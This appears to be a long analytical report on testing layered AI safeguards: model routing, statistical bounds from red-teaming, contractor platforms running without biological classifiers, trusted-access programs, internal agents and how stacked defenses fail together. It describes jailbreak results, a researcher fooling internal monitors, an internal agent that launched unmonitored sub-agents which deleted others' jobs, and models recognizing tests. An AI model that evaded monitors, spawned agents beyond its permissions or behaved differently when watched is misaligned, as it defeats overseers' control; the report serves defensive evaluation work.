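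The score can also depend on how the tester connects. In Anthropic's apps, the switch to Opus 4.8 is automatic and the user receives a notice. The main API blocks the request and returns a reason by default, although a developer can choose to have another model answer. A run that continues with Opus 4.8 in an app would therefore stop under the API's default. Two testers could publish different scores for "Fable 5" without either making a mistake. Neither score would cover an interface where some of the safeguards don't run.

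For the same reason, someone following only the public product can miss progress in the strong model. Three months later, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98 percent of the Firefox trials, up from 88.4 percent. Fable 5.1 still handed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic again judged the cyber performance of those two models to be nearly identical. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the current pair, which is also a single model with two sets of safeguards.

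Routing affects safety tests as well. In June, Anthropic had an automated investigator try to get each product to help with misuse in about 440 scenarios. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible than Opus 4.8, but requests to it fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the conversations. Its result therefore combines the effects of the classifiers, Fable 5's refusals and Opus 4.8's refusals. Testers can make such a result easier to interpret by recording which model answered each request and publishing the share of switched requests with the score.

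### What zero failures can support

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to break a system and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As *p* rises, a clean result becomes less likely. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean result has fallen to 5 percent:

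*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean attempts, the bound is 1 percent. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out a system that fails once in a hundred attempts. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* if the testers find one failure and 6.3/*n* if they find two.

For the 2,000 submissions in the private bounty for Fable 5, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.15 percent on the failure rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 78 percent chance of getting through at least once.

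Even this reading is too generous, because the formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Red-teamers often submit many variations on one idea, and if the idea doesn't work, the hundredth variation adds very little evidence. The bound also depends on what the tester counts. The unnamed partner may have sent many requests, but it tried only 30 public jailbreaks. For the share of public jailbreaks that would work, *n* is 30 and the bound is about 10 percent, however many requests the partner sent with each one. Even that bound assumes the 30 were a random sample, which they probably weren't.

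However many attempts a test includes, the bound covers only the kinds of attack that were tried. The partner and AISI tested the same final version of Fable 5's safeguards, and both sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks. The partner got no harmful answers with its 30 known techniques, but AISI developed a new technique within hours and got harmful answers with it. The partner's result was accurate for those 30 techniques. It is useful for knowing that an unskilled attacker who copies a jailbreak from the internet will probably fail, but it is not evidence about skilled attackers.

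For skilled attackers, time to first success is a better measure than failure rate. Readers can learn which attackers the system has withstood from a statement such as "three experts with full documentation worked for two weeks and found no universal jailbreak." A failure rate of 0.15 percent is much less informative, because a determined attacker does not choose methods at random.

### Ability, safeguards or recognition of the test

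A clean result can have several causes, and they have different implications for the next release.

A deployed system may pass the test because the model cannot do the harmful task. In that case the safeguards have not been tested, and the system could fail once the developer puts a stronger model behind them. Anthropic guarded against this by choosing tasks that weaker models could complete. Running a helpful-only version of the model on the same tasks is a more direct check. If that version also fails to complete them, the full-system test has shown little about the safeguards.

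The safeguards may also be working. To confirm this, the testers need records of the refusals and blocks. Even those records may not show how much protection would remain if one safeguard failed, because several may have been able to stop the same attacks.

A third possibility is that the model recognized the test. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or an overly convenient temptation, and a model that notices them may behave differently than it would with a real user. It might refuse more because it takes the request for a safety test, or help more because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. This is less of a problem for a classifier that reads each request separately than for the model's own refusals.

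Researchers look for signs that a model recognizes a test in what it writes and in its internal activity. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test about as often as Opus 4.8 did, and more often than an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found signs that the model recognized tests without saying so, so a transcript with no mention of a test doesn't rule out recognition. How often a model mentions the possibility also depends on the test. AISI had been working to make its scenarios more realistic, and Mythos 5 very rarely brought up the possibility unprompted in them.

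Anthropic judged that its overall conclusions about how Mythos 5 behaves were unlikely to have changed because the model recognized tests, but the company expects the problem to grow. How much recognition changes behavior matters more than how often it occurs, because recognition doesn't distort the result if a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. One way to check is to suppress the internal patterns associated with recognition and see whether the behavior changes, as Anthropic did in experiments on Mythos 5.

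### When a result expires

A full-system test result can go out of date within days. By June 11, two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had replaced one of its layers, the safeguard against helping rivals develop frontier AI. The original safeguard altered the model's abilities while the model was running. The new one passed requests for such help to an Opus model, as the other classifiers did.

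Developers can change classifiers and system prompts without changing the model, so an old result may no longer apply even if the model's name is the same. For this reason, Anthropic called its figures for harmful replies a snapshot of early June. Replacing the weaker model that answers flagged requests would also change the results, even if Fable 5 and its classifiers stayed the same.

The changes can make a product more permissive. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, because Anthropic thinks this helps defenders more than attackers, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs. It also interrupts defensive coding less often than Fable 5 did. These are reasonable improvements for legitimate users, but an attack that failed against Fable 5 in June might succeed against Fable 5.1, and testers would have to try it again to know.

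Strengthening a safeguard also makes old results unreliable. After government testers found a universal jailbreak in an earlier Anthropic system, Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness. Measurements of the old design then provided little evidence about the new one. Updates also don't always defeat earlier attacks. Trajectory Labs developed one of its jailbreaks against an earlier version of the Fable 5 safeguards, then got it to succeed against the launch version with five days of work.

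Replacing the model can weaken a layer of defense that nobody has changed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening. A developer that replaces its model but keeps its monitor therefore needs to test the two together again.

Repeating every test after every update would be expensive. A cheaper approach is to keep the attacks from earlier tests and automatically rerun them, along with the set of harmless requests, whenever a layer changes. This would quickly show whether an old weakness had returned or false alarms had suddenly increased. It would not find new attacks, so larger changes, such as a new model or a redesigned classifier, still require fresh red-teamers with enough time to look for them.

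## Which test matches the way a model will actually be used?

Even an up-to-date test of the public product covers only one way people use the model behind it. While the public chats with the model in an app, other companies may be building it into their own software, vetted specialists may be using a version with fewer blocks, contractors may be rating its answers, and the developer's staff may be running it as an agent on internal systems. The weights can be identical in all these cases, but the layers of defense around them differ.

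### One model in several configurations

The table pairs each use with the layers that usually surround it. The details vary between developers.

| Use | Layers usually present | Most informative test | Error from relying on another test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Account checks, classifiers, system prompt, safety training, monitoring | Full-system test of the app | A helpful-only score overstates what ordinary users can get |
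| Programming interface (API) | Classifiers and safety training; the customer writes the system prompt and picks the tools, and some monitors may not run | Full-system test through the same interface, with the customer's tools | A test of the app misses differences in blocking and monitoring |
| Trusted-access program | Identity checks, safety training, relaxed classifiers | Test of the version that vetted users get, with their tools | A test of the public product understates what a dishonest member could do |
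| Employees' internal agents | Safety training, partial monitoring, some sandboxing, often with broad permissions | Control evaluation with employees' real permissions and monitors | A jailbreak test reveals little about an agent that misbehaves unprompted |
| Contractors' feedback tools | Whatever the developer and its vendors have switched on | Check that each safeguard runs here, then a test of the version contractors see | A clean result for the public product hides a missing classifier |
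| Open or stolen weights | Safety training, until someone removes it | Helpful-only test | A full-system test counts layers that the new operator doesn't run |

A model's abilities can also spread without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that companies have used this method to build models close to the frontier and released them without comparable safeguards. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making this complaint. But if the complaint is right, someone has to test the copies themselves, because no test of Claude is a good guide to them. A full-system test of Claude includes classifiers that the copies lack, and a helpful-only test may overstate what the copies can do, since copying is imperfect.

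### The contractor platforms at Anthropic

Developers pay contractors to talk to models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (August 14, 2026) that its classifiers against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms these contractors used. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, figures that Zvi Mowshowitz also gives in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). That averages about 2,700 exchanges per person. An exchange is presumably one message and its reply, so there were fewer conversations than exchanges.

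The cause was that traffic from the platforms carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both the blocking and the logging, so finding a suspicious request later required going back to the raw transcripts.

The Next Web reports that the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations rather than only score a fixed set of answers, which made their access similar to a public chat product without the biological classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. The models' safety training presumably still worked, since the flag affected only blocking and logging. However, contractors often rate models still in training, which may refuse less reliably than the finished product.

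After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

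The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this review. A red-teamer's job is to write dangerous requests, so a malicious red-teamer would be hard to tell from an honest one, and Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got such a job at one of its vendors. Staff read 30 of about 378 transcripts. A clean sample of that size is consistent with misuse in up to about a tenth of the transcripts, by the 3/*n* rule for tests without failures. The review also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts.

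Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz doubts that short conversations are so reassuring. Someone who has solved most of the problems in making a weapon may need help with only one more, and a single exchange might provide it. He shares Anthropic's larger worry that there are probably other gaps like it that the company hasn't found.

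Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not consider the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. Because of the discovery, Anthropic has also raised its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a reading of the August document from a security perspective, ties the change to the category for known chemical and biological weapons.

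### Why tests of the public product missed the gap

When Anthropic introduced the classifiers, it reported that in its red-teaming they substantially increased the time and skill needed to get dangerous information. This could have been true of the public product even while contractors' messages bypassed the classifiers. The classifiers check requests sent through the public product because those requests don't carry the internal-use flag. Testers who sent more requests that way, or cleverer ones, would have learned more about the public route but nothing about the contractors' route.

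Better red-teaming doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) compares an automated attacker with participants in the company's bug bounties. The attacker matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight bounty questions and three generations of production classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. This is an impressive way to find weaknesses in a classifier, but it won't find a route on which the classifier is switched off unless somebody points it there.

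A simpler check would probably have worked. The developer lists every route by which a request can reach the model and sends a harmless test message along each one. The classifier is set to block this message, and the developer confirms that the block happens and appears in the logs. Without the logs, an unprotected platform looks the same as one where nobody is asking for anything dangerous.

Outside reviewers can miss the same gap if they see only the developer's account of its safeguards. Someone reviewing the February report would have had no reason to ask about platforms it left out. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic has since committed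 to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information. Those evaluators would have a much better chance of noticing a configuration that the report's writers had forgotten.

### Trusted-access programs

The contractor gap was an accident, but trusted-access programs remove layers of defense on purpose. Using Astra's exploit-writing score in the ordinary product to assess OpenAI's program for vetted defenders would give a result that is off by a factor of almost 40.

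Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards. This seems to mean mainly the classifiers that read requests and answers, because the later Mythos 5.1 kept its trained refusals. The test that best matches this program would therefore use the safety-trained model with those classifiers off and the tools a security professional would give it. A helpful-only score would be a worst case, close to what a member could reach by also getting past the refusals.

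Testers should also consider what happens if a member's account is stolen. The thief would get the relaxed version without passing any of the checks, and the program would then rely mainly on whatever monitoring remains.

Anthropic gives similar access to outside organizations that test its models before release. After models in such tests got into real computer systems in 2026, the company asked every organization testing pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to security practices. At the end of August, it was still developing companion practices for partners using Mythos 5, whose model lacked the same layer of defense, although some of them had been using it since June.

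### Agents inside the companies

The agents that a company's own employees use often differ more from the public product than anything a customer uses. They may work with the company's code, computing clusters and training systems, so a mistake can do a lot of damage. In the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment that is already known, or that appears only in certain situations, is more likely to come from internal use than from external use.

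METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning one that runs without the company's knowledge or permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), small rogue deployments were possible at all four companies. David Rein, a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic, found broad permissions, unmonitored cloud jobs, and monitors that were trivial to jailbreak. But the models were too bad at key parts of the process to cause meaningful damage yet.

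Rein's test also shows how much the exact configuration matters. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that Rein took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors had no access to his notes and brainstorming, although they do cover a model's written reasoning. With that access, they would have caught him almost immediately. METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. That conclusion holds only while models need to write their plans down, and it is now several model generations old.

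Monitoring at Anthropic depended heavily on which tool an employee used. Mowshowitz quotes the company's description of its main system, which reviews records after the fact. For most internal users, one monitor checked all of a model's extended reasoning and answers in the most common agent tools. Another checked a quarter of the cases in those coding tools where an action might have serious effects. The system checked only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. At that rate, an agent that made 100 calls would have about an 18 percent chance of having at least one checked, if the system sampled each call independently.

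After the system caught a call, a later stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two of the tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Staff then read about 50 records a week. These figures describe the system up to mid-July, and Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring because of some outdated instructions. These agents were discovered when they deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. A full-system test of Claude's public app could not have predicted this, because the app has neither the cluster access nor the outdated instructions. Anthropic is now building controls to stop employees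 from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

For some models, internal use is the only deployment. The August report revealed that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. It got a shorter review before internal use, and Anthropic first tried it in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes this but notes that the review consisted mostly of discussions and that much of the evidence for such reviews comes from earlier snapshots. A developer that plans its testing around public releases could easily scrutinize its strongest model less than the weaker models it releases.

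### Is a reduced-safeguard configuration a deployment?

Developers usually use "deployment" only for a release to customers and count test setups and feedback tools as development. The argument against this distinction is that the harm a model can do depends on its abilities, who can use it, which systems it can reach and what layers of defense are in place. Calling the setup a test changes none of these. A configuration with tools and real users can therefore pose the same dangers as a release, with fewer layers to prevent harm. Anthropic's contractor platforms had more users than many commercial products and ran for nearly a year.

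If the argument is right, each such configuration needs its own risk assessment before anyone gets access. The assessors would record who the users are and who checked them, which version of the model they get, which layers are on, what the model can access, and how somebody would notice misuse and stop it. They would also set an end date or a review date, because temporary exceptions tend to last. Even in a short assessment of the contractor platforms, the assessors would have asked whether the classifiers were running.

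Researchers change prompts, tools and safeguards many times a day, so a full assessment for every experiment would bring their work to a halt. The assessment can instead be proportionate to the risk. A ten-minute run in a sealed sandbox with one researcher watching might need only a standard checklist. Opening the same model to thousands of outside workers, or giving it access to a production cluster, should need much more. Anthropic has partly accepted this principle, since its safeguards goal now covers dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" as well as through its products. It also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for problems.

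### Do small, vetted groups make it safe?

Defenders of reduced-safeguard access argue that the users are few and carefully chosen, so the missing layers matter less. This is often reasonable. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model to build a weapon if they had the chance. A program with 500 members picked at random would have about a 0.5 percent chance of including such a person, and good screening would lower that further. With 50,000 members, the chance would be about 39 percent. This argument is therefore much stronger for a small research program than for the contractor platforms, even before considering how well the vendors screened people.

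Members aren't a random sample, because anyone who wants a model with fewer safeguards has a reason to apply. The quality of the vetting therefore matters at least as much as the size of the group. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes going through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which screens security professionals. He found the process not very robust, and once verified, he could get Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware. His access may have been appropriate, since he does offensive security work. This is one person's experience, but it shows how much the program relied on judging him correctly.

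People with approved access can also exceed it. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to its API and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the contractors could use Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology, although Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organizations. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not get the model's weights or any customer data. According to Mowshowitz, the company reviewed the logs and considered the risk low.

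Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, models that anyone can buy. We would expect this if restricting the strongest models kept them away from most criminals, but also if those models had far fewer users or if misuse by vetted users was harder to detect. The cases can't show how much the vetting itself reduced misuse unless we know how many users were in each group and misuse was about as likely to be detected in both.

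The reply is strongest for a small program that checks identities itself, keeps logs and can cut off access quickly. Vetting users offers much less protection against a model that misbehaves on its own. One employee's agents deleted other people's jobs even though the employee was presumably as well vetted as anyone in the company.

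## How do separate safeguards combine into one level of risk?

The simplest way to estimate how much protection several layers give together is to multiply their miss rates. This works only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. The single technique leaves a 1 percent risk, while the ten together leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. But if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that something defeats all ten at once, the risk is at least one in a thousand. The flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms was this kind of shared cause because it switched off both the blocking and the logging.

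### From an attempt to a harmful result

The chain from ability to harm can be written as a product:

*expected harm = number of attempts × P(first layer misses) × P(second layer misses, given that the first missed) × … × P(model succeeds, given that every layer missed) × P(nobody stops the result, given that the model succeeded) × damage*

This product is correct whether or not the layers are independent, because each probability after the first applies only to attempts that got past the earlier layers. Replacing these conditional probabilities with scores from separate tests is a mistake.

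| Factor | Best available estimate |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Crime data and expert judgment; no model test |
| Each layer misses, given that earlier layers missed | Full-system test that records what every layer did |
| The model succeeds once nothing blocks it | Helpful-only test with strong elicitation |
| Nobody stops the result | Drills for the developer's own response; no model test covers the victim's defenses |
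| Damage | Past incidents and expert judgment; no model test |

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in much the same way. Experts estimate the number of attempts and the damage. They use capability tests to judge how often an attempt would succeed with an unprotected model, and safeguard tests to judge how much the safeguards hinder an attempt.

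Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. They assumed that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities. This sets every layer's miss rate to 100 percent, so the results describe the risk without safeguards. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the models. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. Still, several of the factors that no model test measures are among the least certain.

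### One hundred harmful requests

In this invented example, a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a model with its classifier off, then sends the same 100 to the classifier alone. The model refuses 70 and the classifier blocks 80.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Model answers | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Together, the two layers stop 90 of the 100 requests and let 10 through. If the layers were independent, only 6 would get through, which is 30 percent of the 20 that the classifier misses. The model answers 30 percent of requests overall but half of those that the classifier misses, so the second layer is still useful, though less than its overall score implies.

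The layers can fail on the same requests without sharing a flaw, because some requests are harder for both. Suppose 50 of the requests are plain and 50 are disguised as ordinary work. The model answers 5 of the plain ones, and the classifier misses none. Of the disguised ones, the model answers half and the classifier misses 40 percent. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, 50 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10 disguised requests get through. An attacker who sends only disguised requests will get 20 percent of them through, twice the rate in the table.

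The tester can fill in this table only by running each layer on all 100 requests, because in the complete product the classifier would block 80 before the model saw them. The logs would then cover the model's responses to only the remaining 20, of which it would refuse 10. It is a separate problem how to divide credit for the 60 requests that either layer would have stopped on its own.

An error in the joint miss rate changes the final estimate by the same proportion. Suppose 500 people a year each make one attempt, the model succeeds in 40 percent of the attempts that get through, and somebody stops three-quarters of the results. A joint miss rate of 10 percent gives five harmful results a year. The 6 percent rate calculated by assuming the safeguards fail independently would give three.

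### Seven safeguards around one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how real safeguards fail together. They applied seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model that is fairly easy to jailbreak, and repeated the tests with Llama 2, which refuses more readily. They ran their main attack on each safeguard three times, using 100 harmful requests and different random starting points.

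Five of the safeguards can block a request. A guard model classifies requests and answers. Two probes read the main model's internal activity, one early in processing and one in the middle. A filter looks for improbable text, and a simple statistical check looks for odd text without using a model. The other two change how the main model answers. One is a system prompt that encourages refusals, and the other sends the model several altered copies of each request and takes a majority vote.

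The block rates on Vicuna depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| Safeguard | Plain requests | Requests with one fixed machine-made string | Fluent prompts from an automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Middle probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Improbable-text filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Odd-text check | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tester who used only the fixed string would have called the improbable-text filter perfect. Four of these five layers blocked none of the fluent prompts.

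"Joint failure" can refer to three measurements. A tester can attack two safeguards separately and check whether the same harmful requests eventually succeed against both. A tester can also send the same prompt to both safeguards and check whether both let it through. Or the tester can attack the assembled stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed took all three measurements and found that they were not interchangeable.

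When the safeguards were attacked separately, the attacks tended to succeed on the same requests. Excluding the guard model, the correlation between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This isn't strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair was clearly above that. Some requests were easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this difference removed 71 percent of the association on Vicuna and 34 percent on Llama 2. The safeguards weren't independent, but the experiment could not attribute their shared failures to any particular pair.

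Correlations had another problem on the identical prompts. The improbable-text filter and the early probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, so they had a correlation of 1 with each other and with no defense at all.

The attack on the assembled stack gave the most practical result. Without safeguards, the search succeeded on 74 percent of requests. The guard model alone cut this to 3 percent and all seven safeguards together to 2 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers then removed the guard model to see what the other six could do:

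| Estimate for the six remaining safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate rates | About 14% |
| Counting requests that beat all six in separate attacks | 47% |
| Strongest of the six on its own | 65% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 57% |

Multiplying the separate success rates would have made the stack look four times as strong as it was. The 47 percent estimate was also too low, even though it allows for overlap between the safeguards. Luck may be part of the reason. An attack that usually works will still fail in some runs, and each failure is counted as a success for the safeguard being tested. A request had to succeed in all six separate attacks to be counted, so it had six chances to fail by bad luck, compared with one in an attack on the assembled stack.

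Alotaibi and Ahmed instead emphasize interactions, because a layer that rewrites a request changes what the later layers receive. This is clearest with harmless requests. The full stack refused 83 of 100, including 23 that no safeguard refused on its own. A developer who added up the separate refusals would have expected 60.

The study covers two small models from 2023 and single-turn conversations, so its percentages won't apply to a current product. But it gives good reason to distrust an estimate for a stack of safeguards that nobody has attacked as a whole.

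### A gate that sent requests past the later layers

The order of the layers can also create a weakness. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, first built a defense with a risk gate at the front so that harmless requests could skip the protective steps. A classifier scored each request, and only those it flagged went through those steps.

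The gate cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these reached the model with no added defense. They made up 39 percent of the requests but 73 percent of the successful attacks. The next layer was never applied to the requests the gate cleared, so it missed all of them, however well it had done in its own test. OpenAI's two-stage input classifier has a similar structure, because its slower model assesses only the messages that the fast topic check flags, but the main model's refusals and the output classifier can still catch what the topic check misses.

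Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate. Their final design adds protective instructions to every request, then has the model reread its own answer in a fresh context and substitute a refusal if the answer looks harmful. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, attacks from a fixed set succeeded 9.7 percent of the time against this design, 26.3 percent against the gated version, and 34 percent with no defense. The gated version had no check on the answers, so removing the gate doesn't explain the whole improvement.

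The researchers saved the answers that the check on answers suppressed, so they could measure what each layer added. The better of the two kinds of protective instruction let 20.3 percent of attacks through on its own, and both together let 18.3 percent through. Adding the check on answers stopped nearly half of the remaining attacks, cutting the rate to 9.7 percent. The second set of instructions added little because both sets depend on the model continuing to follow them while it reads the attacker's text, whereas the check on answers runs separately from that text.

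The extra protection raised Qwen's rate of wrongful refusals from 9.6 to 19.6 percent on benchmark requests that were harmless but written to resemble harmful ones. The instructions caused most of these refusals.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Even a low joint miss rate can give poor protection against someone who keeps trying. If each independent attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

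*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each try has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 tries give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this calculation may not hold when attackers adapt or requests differ in difficulty.

They also tested repetition by sending Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When they sent each request once, an AI grader judged none of the answers harmful. When they sent each request 100 times, the grader found at least one harmful answer for half of them. The figure was 100 percent under a cruder method that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase. Some of those answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. A grader that makes occasional mistakes has 100 chances to make one on each request, so testers need to check the grading as carefully as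 the attack.

The formula can also exaggerate the risk. If one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1 percent, but someone who repeats one randomly chosen request 100 times still has only a 1 percent chance of success. Someone who tries all 100 requests is certain to succeed. For this reason, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats repeated attempts at one request separately from attempts that each use a new request.

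Published results fit this pattern. VentureBeat reports how often Claude Opus 4.6 fell to attacks that hid instructions in material it read while using a computer. Without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Eight independent attempts would have reached that rate. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent.

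Bayoumi and colleagues gave an attacking model ten attempts at each harmful request. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the success rate on the fixed set.

| Target | Fixed set | Ten attempts | Ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no defense | 34.0% | 74.3% | 98% |
| Qwen, layered defense | 9.7% | 45.0% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, no defense | 21.7% | 47.7% | 91% |
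| Llama 3.1, layered defense | 4.0% | 11.7% | 34% |

The comparison is rough because the attacking model wrote its own prompts instead of using the fixed ones. But every measured rate is well above the fixed-set rate and well below the formula's prediction. Differences between requests probably explain much of this. Because of them, multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates the risk, and the repeated-attempts formula overestimates the chance that someone who keeps pursuing the same request will succeed.

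Most of the rise in successful attacks on Qwen came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from the answers. In a sample of 100 requests, fixed attacks got past the layered defense on 11. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 41 without seeing the answers and on 48 when it could see them.

A layer that blocks nothing can still help by limiting the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure has a 5 percent chance of getting the account banned for good. The attacker then has about a 17 percent chance of ever succeeding, compared with 63 percent over 100 attempts without bans. A test that sends each request once would not measure the effect of the bans.

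### When can layer scores be multiplied?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that multiplying the miss rates of two defenses accurately predicted their joint miss rate in one case but not in another. The study covered defenses that check an AI agent's actions before they run, using 560 actions that the defenses should have blocked. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4 percent of them and an AI judge missed 10.5 percent. Multiplying these rates predicts a joint miss rate of 1.4 percent, and the measured rate was 1.3 percent. For two AI judges that each missed 10.5 percent, multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 1.1 percent, but the measured rate was 5.2 percent.

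The rules match patterns in the text and the judges assess its meaning, which may be why their mistakes overlapped so little. Choosing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage. Yang found no link in the data between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but did not establish that the two were independent. The rules alone missed 53 percent of a set of actions from areas they weren't written for.

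One layer's score may also improve without making the whole stack safer. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but it caught no dangerous action that any group of three judges had missed.

How human review is counted can change the result just as much. One judge missed 1.4 percent of the actions if passing a case to a person counted as stopping it, and 9.8 percent if it didn't. The right figure for the chain depends on whether anyone is there to review the cases, and how quickly.

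Multiplying separate scores is therefore defensible as a rough estimate when the layers rely on different information, the testers measured them on the same kinds of request, and no layer changes another layer's input or causes that layer to be skipped. A network barrier and safety training may well meet these conditions, because wording that persuades the model doesn't open the network. Testers should still check a sample of attempts against both layers and look for a setting or an account that could disable both.

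Developers need a measured joint failure rate when the layers are similar models, when one layer decides whether another runs, or when a release depends on the combined rate being very low. Without one, the cautious assumption is that the stack misses as much as its best single layer, which would be 20 requests in the invented example. Because very low rates take many attempts to measure, developers are most tempted to multiply the layers' separate rates when the result is hardest to check. By the 3/*n* rule, a claim that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 gets through needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure.

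### Does an adaptive attacker make these rates meaningless?

Determined attackers don't choose their methods at random, so one can argue that a fixed miss rate can't predict how often they will get through. The seven-layer study supports this objection. Its guard model let through 3 percent of attacks from the first automated search, but 19 percent from an attacking model that rewrote its own prompts. The second attacker tried about one-thirtieth as many candidate prompts, so more attempts can't explain its success. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the combination of stack, attacker and protected model.

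Adaptation can also change which defense looks better. On Llama 3.1, fixed attacks succeeded 8 percent of the time against one kind of protective instruction and 7 percent against the other. With ten attempts per request, the rates rose to 16.3 and 31.3 percent, so attacks succeeded about twice as often against the instruction that had looked slightly better.

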